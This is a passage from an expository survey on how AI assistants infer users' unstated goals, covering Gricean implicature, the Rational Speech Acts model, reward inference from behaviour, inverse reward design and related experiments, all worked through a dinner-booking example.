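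Leaving something out can also carry an implicature. In another example, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies "Somewhere in the South of France", which is too vague to help. A cooperative speaker who knew the town would have named it, so the speaker presumably doesn't know. An assistant could likewise infer from the dinner request that the guest has no dietary restrictions, because the user would have mentioned any.

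On Grice's account, such reasoning requires both people to have the relevant background knowledge and to know or assume that they both have it. Information shared in this way is part of their *common ground*, a term Grice introduced to pragmatics in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who each believe they are meeting at noon. Their beliefs match, but the meeting isn't part of their common ground until the belief is mutual.

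A user who told the assistant last month that their partner is vegetarian may leave this out of today's request because they assume the assistant already knows. If the assistant kept no record of the earlier conversation, it may take the omission to mean that there are no dietary restrictions.

### From maxims to probabilities

Grice explains why a hearer may draw a conclusion, but he gives no way to calculate how confident the hearer should be. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, proposed one, which developed into the Rational Speech Acts model. It has three steps. The first is an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows only which intents a request fits and treats them as equally likely. The second is a *speaker*, who tends to choose requests from which the literal listener would recover the right intent. The third is a *pragmatic listener*, who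 knows how the speaker chooses and reasons backwards from the request to the intent:

Speaker: S(request | intent) ∝ L₀(intent | request)^α

Pragmatic listener: L₁(intent | request) ∝ S(request | intent) × P(intent)

L₀ is the literal listener's probability, P(intent) is how likely the intent was before the request, and ∝ means "proportional to". The parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours informative requests. When α is zero, the speaker picks at random among the requests that fit. As α grows, the speaker more reliably picks the most informative one.

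Suppose the user has one of two equally likely intents, "any restaurant" or "vegetarian only", and can make one of two requests, "somewhere to eat" or "somewhere vegetarian". The first request fits both intents, and the second fits only the vegetarian one. Let α be 1.

| | "Somewhere to eat" | "Somewhere vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability of "any restaurant" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Literal listener's probability of "vegetarian only" | 1/2 | 1 |
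| Chance that a speaker who wants any restaurant makes this request | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who wants vegetarian only makes this request | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of "any restaurant" | 3/4 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability of "vegetarian only" | 1/4 | 1 |

A speaker who needs vegetarian food can ask for "somewhere to eat" or "somewhere vegetarian". The literal listener would recover the intent half the time from the first request and every time from the second, so the speaker chooses between them in the ratio 1/2 to 1, or with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A speaker who would accept any restaurant always says "somewhere to eat". That request is therefore three times as likely from a speaker who would accept any restaurant as from one who needs vegetarian food, and the pragmatic listener who hears it puts 3/4 on "any restaurant". With α at 3, the figure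 would be 9/10, because a speaker who needs vegetarian food would leave out the word "vegetarian" with a probability of only 1/9.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on people. Participants saw three objects of varying shape and colour. One group bet on which word, such as "blue" or "circle", a speaker would use for a particular object. A second group heard the word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word unfamiliar to them. Their bets showed how much each object stood out regardless of the word's meaning, and the model used them as its prior. The first group's bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 and the second group's at 0.99. The second group's correlation was still 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed the easy cases, where the model predicted 0% or 100%.

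So people seem to reason about what a speaker could have said instead. But the experiment kept every possible meaning on the screen and asked about a choice between single words. A user with a half-formed plan for Friday doesn't see the possible meanings listed, and may never have compared "somewhere vegetarian" with "somewhere to eat".

### When the user simply forgot

The speaker in the model may choose the vague request, but never by oversight. Suppose instead that a user whose guest is vegetarian forgets to consider diet with probability *f*, and otherwise chooses as before. That user will type "somewhere to eat" with probability f + (1 − f)/3. With equal priors, the probability of "any restaurant" after that request becomes:

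P(any restaurant | "somewhere to eat") = 3 / (4 + 2f)

If nobody forgets, this probability is the 3/4 from before. If half forget, it is 3/5. If everyone forgets, it is 1/2, the same as before the request, so the omission is not evidence of anything. The assistant can't tell from the message which case applies.

This matters when the assistant has to act. Suppose it checks a menu for vegetarian dishes whenever it estimates at least a 30% chance that they are needed. An assistant that treats the omission as a careful choice estimates 25% and skips the check. If half of the users with vegetarian guests forget to mention them, the correct estimate is 40% and it should have checked. The problem remains with more realistic priors. If one guest in ten is vegetarian, an assistant that assumes careful wording will lower its estimate to less than 4%, when it should stay at 10% for forgetful users.

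The effort of typing has a milder effect in the same direction. If the extra word makes "somewhere vegetarian" half as appealing, users who need vegetarian food will choose the two requests equally often, and the 3/4 falls to 2/3.

Under Grice's definition, speakers imply something only if they are aware of what their words require the hearer to suppose and expect the hearer to be able to work it out. A user who never thought about the guest's diet therefore hasn't implied anything about it. Grice also notes that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. The forgetful user breaks the first maxim of Quantity, which is to give as much information as is needed, without either the user or the model noticing.

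### Which mistake is safer?

An assistant that doesn't know how deliberately its user writes can read too much into careless wording or too little into careful wording. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these mistakes for robots that learn what a person wants by watching them act. A *literal* human just pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* human acts to teach the robot the goal. A literal robot assumes the human is literal. A pedagogic robot, the counterpart of the pragmatic listener, assumes the human is pedagogic.

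In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person walks on the pavement. With equal priors, the literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden, while the pedagogic robot is certain of it. If the person just happened to prefer the pavement, the pedagogic robot has concluded far too much, much as the assistant does when it takes a missing word as proof that the guest eats meat.

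Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of error is never the cheaper one. In any game where person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof compares each pairing with the next one in the ranking. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. A pedagogic human also does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, again by definition. Finally, a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

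The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The theorem doesn't imply that it does better on average, since a pedagogic robot does at least as well whenever people are teaching. To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player points, so there were eight possible rules. Some participants played only for their own points. The others also earned a bonus based on how well a learner did after seeing their path.

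As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot watching people who weren't teaching was less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because only 70% of those people behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways.

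Giving the pedagogic robot a better model of people didn't help either. A model can predict behaviour well overall by being accurate about actions that only one goal could explain, but the goal is already clear from those actions. To improve inference, the model has to be accurate about ambiguous actions. Similarly, an assistant that assumes users say what they mean could be right about most requests and still misread the vague ones.

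Although walking through a grid is very different from typing a request, the result gives assistants a reason to treat an omission as weak evidence. It also gives them a reason to choose a restaurant that works either way, or to ask, when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

### Does the answer follow the intent or the phrasing?

Assistants can also be too sensitive to a user's exact wording. A traveller who is late for a flight might ask for a faster way to Terminal B, or for a shortcut because the terminal is so far away. Both requests have the same intent, so they should get the same help. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) say a model comprehends intent if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers (*consistency*) and prompts with different intents produce different distributions (*sensitivity*). The definition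 uses distributions because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A looser version requires only that scores given to the answers match, so that "three" and "3" can count as the same.

One way to measure how much of a user's intent a model recovers from the wording is to divide the variance of its answers into three shares that add up to 1. The first comes from differences in intent, and the second from differences in phrasing when the intent is the same. The third is residual variation, which appears even when the same prompt is repeated. If a model understands its users, the share from intent should be large and the share from phrasing close to zero.

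GPT-4.1 wrote the test questions, 24 in each of five domains: transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question asks for a numerical estimate and has a blank that can be filled in 12 ways, each of which counts as a separate intent. For example, one question asks how many kilocalories an adult uses in an hour of a given activity, such as walking, running or cycling.

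Rewording a question without changing its meaning is hard even for people, so Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 translate each question into one language, then another, and then back into English. At least one of the languages in between was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. Automatic checks removed versions whose meaning had changed, and from 500 versions of each question the researchers kept the ten that differed most. Two people then checked a sample of 200 versions. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91% did.

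Five open models answered every version 25 times, producing nearly 1.8 million answers. Three were LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the other three.

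The averages over all five models come from two checks on the method. Kunievsky and Evans varied the number of answers per prompt in one check and the statistical distribution they assumed in the other.

| Estimate | Intent | Phrasing | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check, 25 answers per prompt | 0.385 | 0.157 | 0.458 |
| First check, 5 answers per prompt | 0.387 | 0.158 | 0.455 |
| Second check, normal distribution | 0.392 | 0.266 | 0.342 |
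| Second check, heavy-tailed distribution | 0.445 | 0.268 | 0.287 |

The share for intent is fairly stable, at around 0.4. The share for phrasing varies more, from about 0.16 in the first check to 0.27 in the second, so the exact size of the phrasing effect is uncertain.

Individual questions also varied widely around these averages. When the smallest model estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, 93% of the variance was residual, and its answers for morning and evening were nearly indistinguishable. When the 70-billion-parameter model estimated waiting times, 76% of the variance came from what the person was waiting for. But for one question about how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events, phrasing accounted for 69%. Some phrasings produced mostly answers of around 40 hours, and others mostly answers above 100.

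The larger models were more sensitive to both intent and phrasing, while the smaller models' answers varied so much that neither had much effect. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did almost as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model on an index that combines the measures. The two families also differ in training, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

Kunievsky and Evans accept that a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, and say that they are measuring something other than accuracy. A model trained only on economic data from 2020 may understand a question about 2023 but give the same outdated answer however the user phrases it, because it lacks the facts. Kunievsky and Evans also show how to include accuracy by scoring each answer as right or wrong and dividing up the variance of those scores. This would show whether errors cluster around particular intents or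 phrasings.

The reply works for errors of knowledge but less well for a consistent misunderstanding. An assistant that always took "moderately priced" to mean "as cheap as possible" would give the same answer across phrasings and a different one for "expensive", so it would pass both conditions. If it made the same mistake every time, the right-or-wrong scores would have no variance to divide, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. To detect the misunderstanding, someone would have to compare the answers with what users wanted.

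The study's standard of zero sensitivity to phrasing is also in some tension with Grice's view that a choice of words can itself carry meaning. A reviewer who writes that a singer made a series of sounds closely matching the score of "Home Sweet Home" implies that she sang badly, and a reader who treated this as equivalent to "she sang" would miss the criticism. The study discards versions whose meaning changed, which is meant to exclude such cases, but the standard makes sense only when the versions really are equivalent.

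For the dinner request, the bigger limitation is that the test prompts state their intents, with "walking" and "running" both in the text. The study measures whether a model can identify a stated goal across different phrasings, which a model could do perfectly without any information about the guest's diet.

### Detecting an intent without acting on it

A model may fail to act on an intent even when the wording reveals it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Alex Kwon (2026) studied people who share something they have made, some wanting recognition and others a critique. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that begin differently but end with the same words, such as presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now. In one message the sender is proud of the thing and rarely shares what they make, and in the other the sender wants to hear about its flaws.

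Kwon then used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If the probe can tell the two kinds of message apart from the numbers computed when the model is about to reply, those numbers contain information about the sender's intent. The probe was right essentially every time in six open models from four families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

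Kwon ran several controls, because probes can succeed for uninteresting reasons. The probe might simply have learned particular words, so Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance on the same test (0.46 to 0.48). The probe might also have been detecting requests of any kind, since only the senders who wanted critique were asking for something. When both kinds of sender made an explicit request, the probe still reached 0.96 to 1.00 at its best layer in the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for counting words. Probes also worked on the base versions of two of the models, so the information doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

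The replies were less impressive. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it didn't offer unsolicited feedback. In the table below, *steering* means shifting the model's internal state while it writes, in a direction learned from the difference between the two intents.

| Model | Honoured by default | Honoured with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
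| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Three of the six models honoured the wish only 57% to 65% of the time, although the probe could read it from their internal state. The other three honoured it in most cases, and steering made little difference to them. The scoring used a simple word list, but three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing which came from steering, and their majority verdicts showed the same improvement.

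Steering worked for the three weaker models, and in the two where Kwon tried 48 random directions of the same strength, none had as large an effect. But in the two smaller Qwen models, steering also suppressed most of the feedback that other senders had explicitly requested. An ordinary instruction stating what the sender wanted worked nearly as well, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.65 to 0.93. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 0.45, apparently because the model interpreted the hint as encouragement to help.

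It is less clear how far this result applies to intent in general. Kwon gave the probe labelled examples of only two intents, whereas an assistant has to find the right one among countless possibilities without labels. A model may also produce its reply without using the information that a probe can extract. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, the probe was already perfectly accurate several layers before steering began to affect behaviour. Kwon considers this consistent with a model that detects the intent but fails to use it, but notes that the same pattern is common for features that models do use.

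Kwon also tested intents that senders only hinted at, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95, but counting words now scored 0.65, so the words in the hints revealed some of the intent. The failure to act was weaker and less uniform for these messages. When the contrast was between people who want support and people who want solutions, the probe scored only 0.71 to 0.86, and steering in the learned direction did no better than steering in a random one.

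Kwon acknowledges that a person who is proud of a birdhouse may still welcome a gentle suggestion, so offering one is not necessarily a failure. Most of the messages came from templates, and Kwon wrote the 23 more natural ones used as a check. All of these messages contain clues to the sender's intent, whereas the dinner request contains no clues to the guest's diet.

### Filling in what nobody stated

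The most direct evidence here on unstated requirements is still the study by Yang and colleagues, which found that models met 41.1% of them almost every time. The researchers chose requirements that many developers would plausibly share, such as a warning about visas in travel advice. These are mostly public details, so the figure is weak evidence of how well models infer private ones.

Stating a requirement helped, though not always by much. On average, models met requirements 22.6% less often when the prompt didn't state them, and in the worst case 93.1% less often. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may help a model infer what the developer left out.

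Whether a model correctly guessed an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Success rates varied across prompts more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A user who adds an unrelated instruction may therefore lose a default behavior they were relying on.

Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to say. Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that models met 65.2% of them without being told. Stating the unneeded ones does some harm, since models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows. Grice wasn't sure he needed his maxim against giving too much information, since the excess might only waste time, but he noted that it could also confuse the hearer.

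Yang and colleagues therefore searched for the best set of requirements to state, using Llama 3.3. The search tested different combinations and tended to drop requirements that the model already met by default. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the search needed a full list of requirements and an automatic test for each. A developer who will use a prompt thousands of times can justify that work, but someone booking dinner can't. The search also wouldn't help if they forgot the guest's diet, because it only chooses among requirements already on the list.

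### Do the results apply to current models?

None of these three studies tested a current frontier model. Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, Kunievsky and Evans used the LLaMA 3 and Gemma 3 families, and Kwon used open models of similar age. The specific failure rates are therefore a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

Some of these failures will probably shrink as models improve. In Kwon's sample, the three models that often ignored a wish for recognition all had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model honoured it 78% of the time, better than those three but below the best small models. Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini also did well despite their size, so training seems to matter as well as scale. The o3-mini result suggests that stronger models will also guess more public details.

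Sensitivity to phrasing is harder to predict, because among the models Kunievsky and Evans tested, the larger ones were more sensitive. They leave reasoning models and models that use tools to future work. Kwon expects frontier models to show the same gap between detecting an intent internally and acting on it, but outsiders can't check because developers don't give them access to those models' internal states.

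The problem of the forgetful user doesn't depend on a model's size, and a more capable model could even do worse. If training on human conversation teaches a model to infer as much from omissions as an attentive listener would, it will become more confident that a user who didn't mention diet has no vegetarian guest. That confidence would be justified if the user had chosen their words with care, but the user who typed the dinner request forgot to mention the guest.

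## How can behaviour count as evidence of a goal?

The dinner request gives no clue to the guest's diet, but the user's past actions might. The user may have picked a vegetarian restaurant the last time this guest came, or deleted a steakhouse from a shortlist. The assistant needs a rule for turning such actions into beliefs about what the user wants. Researchers developed most of these rules for robots, and they represent the person's goal as a *reward function*, which scores outcomes by how well they serve that person.

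In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the system learns by trial and error how to score well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the system instead observes someone's behaviour, assumes that the person is acting well or nearly well by their own standards, and looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Usually more than one would. Someone who grinds beans every morning probably wants coffee, but their behaviour also fits a reward function that scores all outcomes equally, because any behaviour is optimal under that function. The system therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidates. Early algorithms, for example, preferred the reward function under which the observed behaviour outscored the alternatives by the widest margin.

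### One formula for many signals

People also reveal what they want when they compare two options, correct a mistake or switch a machine off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one model covers all of these. The model treats each signal as a choice the person made from a set of options, often without thinking of it as one.

The *choice set*, C, contains the options the person could have picked. It is explicit when an app shows two restaurants side by side, but usually the system has to assume what was in it. The *grounding function*, ψ, translates each option into the outcome it stands for. This step is necessary because a reward function scores outcomes, and pressing "cancel" or saying a sentence has no score of its own. Finally, the model assumes that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they pick better options more often, but not always:

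P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person picked, r is their reward function, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could lead to several outcomes, the formula uses their average reward. The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses. When β is zero they pick at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for options that are close to the best on average, and as little else about them as possible.

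The system starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

The signals differ only in what they use for C and ψ.

| Signal | What the person chose from | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the user taps one of two restaurants | The two restaurants | That restaurant |
| Demonstration: the user makes a booking while the assistant observes | Every booking they could have made | That booking |
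| Correction: the user moves the table from eight to seven | Every change they could have made | The assistant's plan, adjusted to fit the change |
| Switch-off: the user stops the assistant halfway | Stopping it or doing nothing | The plan as far as it got, or the finished plan |
| Sentence: "somewhere vegetarian" | Everything they could have said | Any outcome that fits the words, all equally likely |
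| State of a room: there is no meat in the user's kitchen | Every state their behaviour could have left it in | The past actions that would lead to that state |

When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm at one point in its movement, the grounding function spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the path. Similarly, an assistant that moves a restaurant booking to seven might also move the taxi an hour earlier.

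When the signal is a sentence, the formula compares it with what else the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model.

### Working through a restaurant choice

Suppose the assistant offers a vegetarian restaurant and a steakhouse, and the user picks the vegetarian one. The reward is 1 for the kind of restaurant the user wants and 0 for the other. Before the choice, the assistant assigned a probability of 0.3 to the user wanting vegetarian food and 0.7 to the user wanting steak.

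With β at 2, a user who wants vegetarian food picks the vegetarian restaurant with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A user who wants steak picks it by mistake with probability 0.12. After the choice, the probability of "wants vegetarian" is therefore:

(0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) ≈ 0.76

If β is 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The same choice then raises the assistant's estimate only to about 0.41, because a less reliable chooser could easily have picked the vegetarian restaurant even if they wanted steak.

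Now suppose the steakhouse was full. The user had only one option and would have picked it regardless of what they wanted, so the estimate should stay at 0.3.

| What the assistant assumes | Probability of "wants vegetarian" |
|---|---|
| Both restaurants had tables, β = 2 | 0.76 |
| Both restaurants had tables, β = 0.5 | 0.41 |
| The steakhouse was full with probability 1/2, β = 2 | 0.42 |
| The steakhouse was full | 0.30 |

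Being unsure about the options can therefore weaken the evidence about as much as being unsure about the person.

A switch-off is also weaker evidence than a choice between the two restaurants. Suppose the user cancels while the assistant is booking the steakhouse, and that having no booking is worth 0.5, since they can still make one themselves. With β at 2, the estimate rises from 0.3 to only 0.54. Cancelling shows that the user prefers no booking to the steakhouse, which is a smaller difference in reward than the one between the right restaurant and the wrong one.

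The formula multiplies β by the reward, so an assistant can't separate the two from behaviour alone. Someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully will act just like someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. The assistant has to get either β or the reward from another source.

Combining signals is also risky. Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, which assumes that once the reward function is known, one signal gives no further information about the next. With β at 2, each steakhouse booking divides the odds of "wants vegetarian" by about 7.4. After ten bookings, the probability falls from 0.3 to about one in a billion. If all ten were client dinners, evidence about other people has made the assistant almost certain about Friday's guest. A better model would let the reward depend on who is coming.

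### When the system is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the general form of the error in the full steakhouse example. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a customer buys the expensive one because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the customer compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

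Freedman and colleagues sorted a robot's errors about which options a person had into five classes. The classes depend on whether the person could have picked the best option, and on whether the robot's assumed set of options is too small, too large or only partly overlaps with the real one. They simulated 24 cases of each class in small grid worlds, where a robot inferred preferences from a path a simulated person chose. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. The median was zero in every class, so the error often didn't affect how well the robot did.

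The worst class had an average regret of 2.06, compared with 0.23 for the next worst, and its worst single case reached 24.7. In this class, the person's real choices did not include the best option and only partly overlapped with the choices the robot assumed they had. The person's choice could then be the worst of those the robot assumed, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what they wanted.

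The same thing could happen with dinner. Suppose a user who wants to spend little finds only two tables free, at £90 and £100 a head, and takes the cheaper one. If the assistant treats the choice as one between restaurants at £30, £40 and £90, it will infer that the user likes to spend money.

Some errors about the choice set do no harm on average. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected regret is therefore zero when the two opposite errors are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a large choice set. In the dinner example, including the £100 restaurant in the assumed set would at least show the assistant that the user had turned down something more expensive.

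That advice has an exception, because their argument for it only applies if the person had at least two real options. When the steakhouse was full, the user had only one. If they wanted steak, an assistant that assumes the larger set still updates in the wrong direction, from 0.3 to 0.76. It would do better to check whether the steakhouse had a table. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could confirm the choice set with the person when their choice looks implausible given the options. They sampled most of their choice sets at random, so their figures don't show how often people's real limitations cause each kind of error.

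### When people act in order to inform

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who wants a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out the spare beans than to make a cup efficiently in silence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore models the person and the robot as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Because they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so neither needs a separate incentive.

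The main result of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is that doing what you value most can be the wrong way to show a robot your goal, even when the robot expects you to act that way. In the paper's example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items. After seeing which ones, the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

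Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them, and one of each is worth 1.00. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples. The robot then infers a preference for staples and makes 90, which are worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more.

The all-staples route is worth 92(1 − θ) in total and the mixed route is worth 51, so the mixed route is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the mixed route stops being better when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

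Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from one demonstration. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. The expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrations visited both good areas. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as fairly reliable. If it modelled the person's behaviour as random, it learned nothing. If it modelled the behaviour as perfect, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same perfect path.

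Unlike people, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned. The best joint strategy also requires teacher and robot to agree on a code in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Still, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an experiment in which inverse reinforcement learning worked better when people were showing a task to someone than when they were just doing it. But Milli and Dragan found that a robot that assumes people are teaching can do worse than one that assumes they are just doing the task.

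Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later made such games easier to solve. Their paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from an action still depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. For example, if a user sends an assistant a link to a restaurant as an example of what they like, the restaurant's price is evidence of how much they want to spend only if they would have sent a different link had they wanted to spend more.

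### A stated objective is also only evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even an explicitly written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot does well in tests on maps with dirt and grass, but then it encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight into the lava.

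*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they expect the robot to be used:

P(stated | true, training) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

The Boltzmann formula applies here too, with the possible reward functions as the choice set. Each function's grounding is the behaviour it produces on the training maps. Those maps contain no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one Alice wrote. The robot therefore can't tell which she meant, and it should be uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass.

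A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still enter the lava, because if it maximises its average estimate, it behaves as though that average were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it plan for the worst case, scoring each square with the least favourable of the reward functions it considered plausible. On test maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, it headed for a target that both recognised. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained only on familiar terrain labelled each square first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned from those labels and also work out where to be uncertain.

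Standing instructions to an assistant raise the same issue. Suppose a user wrote "always pick the nearest place" while booking solo lunches. That is good evidence of what the user wants for lunch, but weaker evidence for a Friday dinner with a guest, where the nearest place may be a steakhouse. To apply inverse reward design, the assistant would need to know which situations the user had in mind, and it may not be able to tell from the instruction.

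A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". An assistant that worked this way might never suggest a new restaurant. The researchers therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their model also treats the designer's errors as random, although people probably overlook the same kinds of things repeatedly.

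### What the state of a room reveals

People forget to mention many preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot that Alice sends to a purple door. She doesn't tell it to avoid a vase on the way. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

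Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference from a single snapshot. For each candidate reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the action sequences by which Alice could have left the room as it is now. It favours the reward functions that make the present state likely. The robot adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified.

Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others in small grid worlds. One followed the specified reward literally, and two penalised changes to the environment in different ways. The literal robot broke the vase and the others avoided it. Penalising changes failed when Alice wanted something changed. In one test, a toy train would stop unless someone replaced its battery, and Alice's instructions didn't mention the train. Only the robot that simulated the past kept the train running, because it could see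 that one battery was gone and the train was still working. In another test, that robot received no instructions. It saw apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice had been picking them, and picked more.

The robot failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The fact that the vase was intact was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Oddly, the robot did better without information about where Alice had started, because it then had to account for routes that passed the vase.

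The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she wants it intact. But if the robot assumes she had 100 steps to pick apples and she picked only two, it infers that she doesn't much want them.

In every test, the researchers gave the robot an exact model of how the environment worked and specified which features might matter. Without such a model, it is hard to distinguish what people caused from what would have happened anyway. A digital assistant faces this difficulty with a user's files and settings. An empty Friday evening in the calendar may mean that the user protects their Fridays, or that they don't use the calendar for social plans. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, describes a system that handles tasks beyond grid worlds by learning the relevant features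 itself.

Goals inferred from the present state can conflict with instructions, because the present state tends to favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually asks for a change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward from the instruction, with an adjustable weight, and suggest that a robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what to do. They are also unsure whether a robot should take on inferred tasks, since it might pick apples when Alice has asked for something else.

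### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Every method so far assumes something about how well people choose. A user who books a steakhouse for a vegetarian guest may have wanted steak regardless, or may have forgotten the guest's diet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an assistant can't learn which kinds of mistake its user makes from observation alone, no matter how long it observes them.

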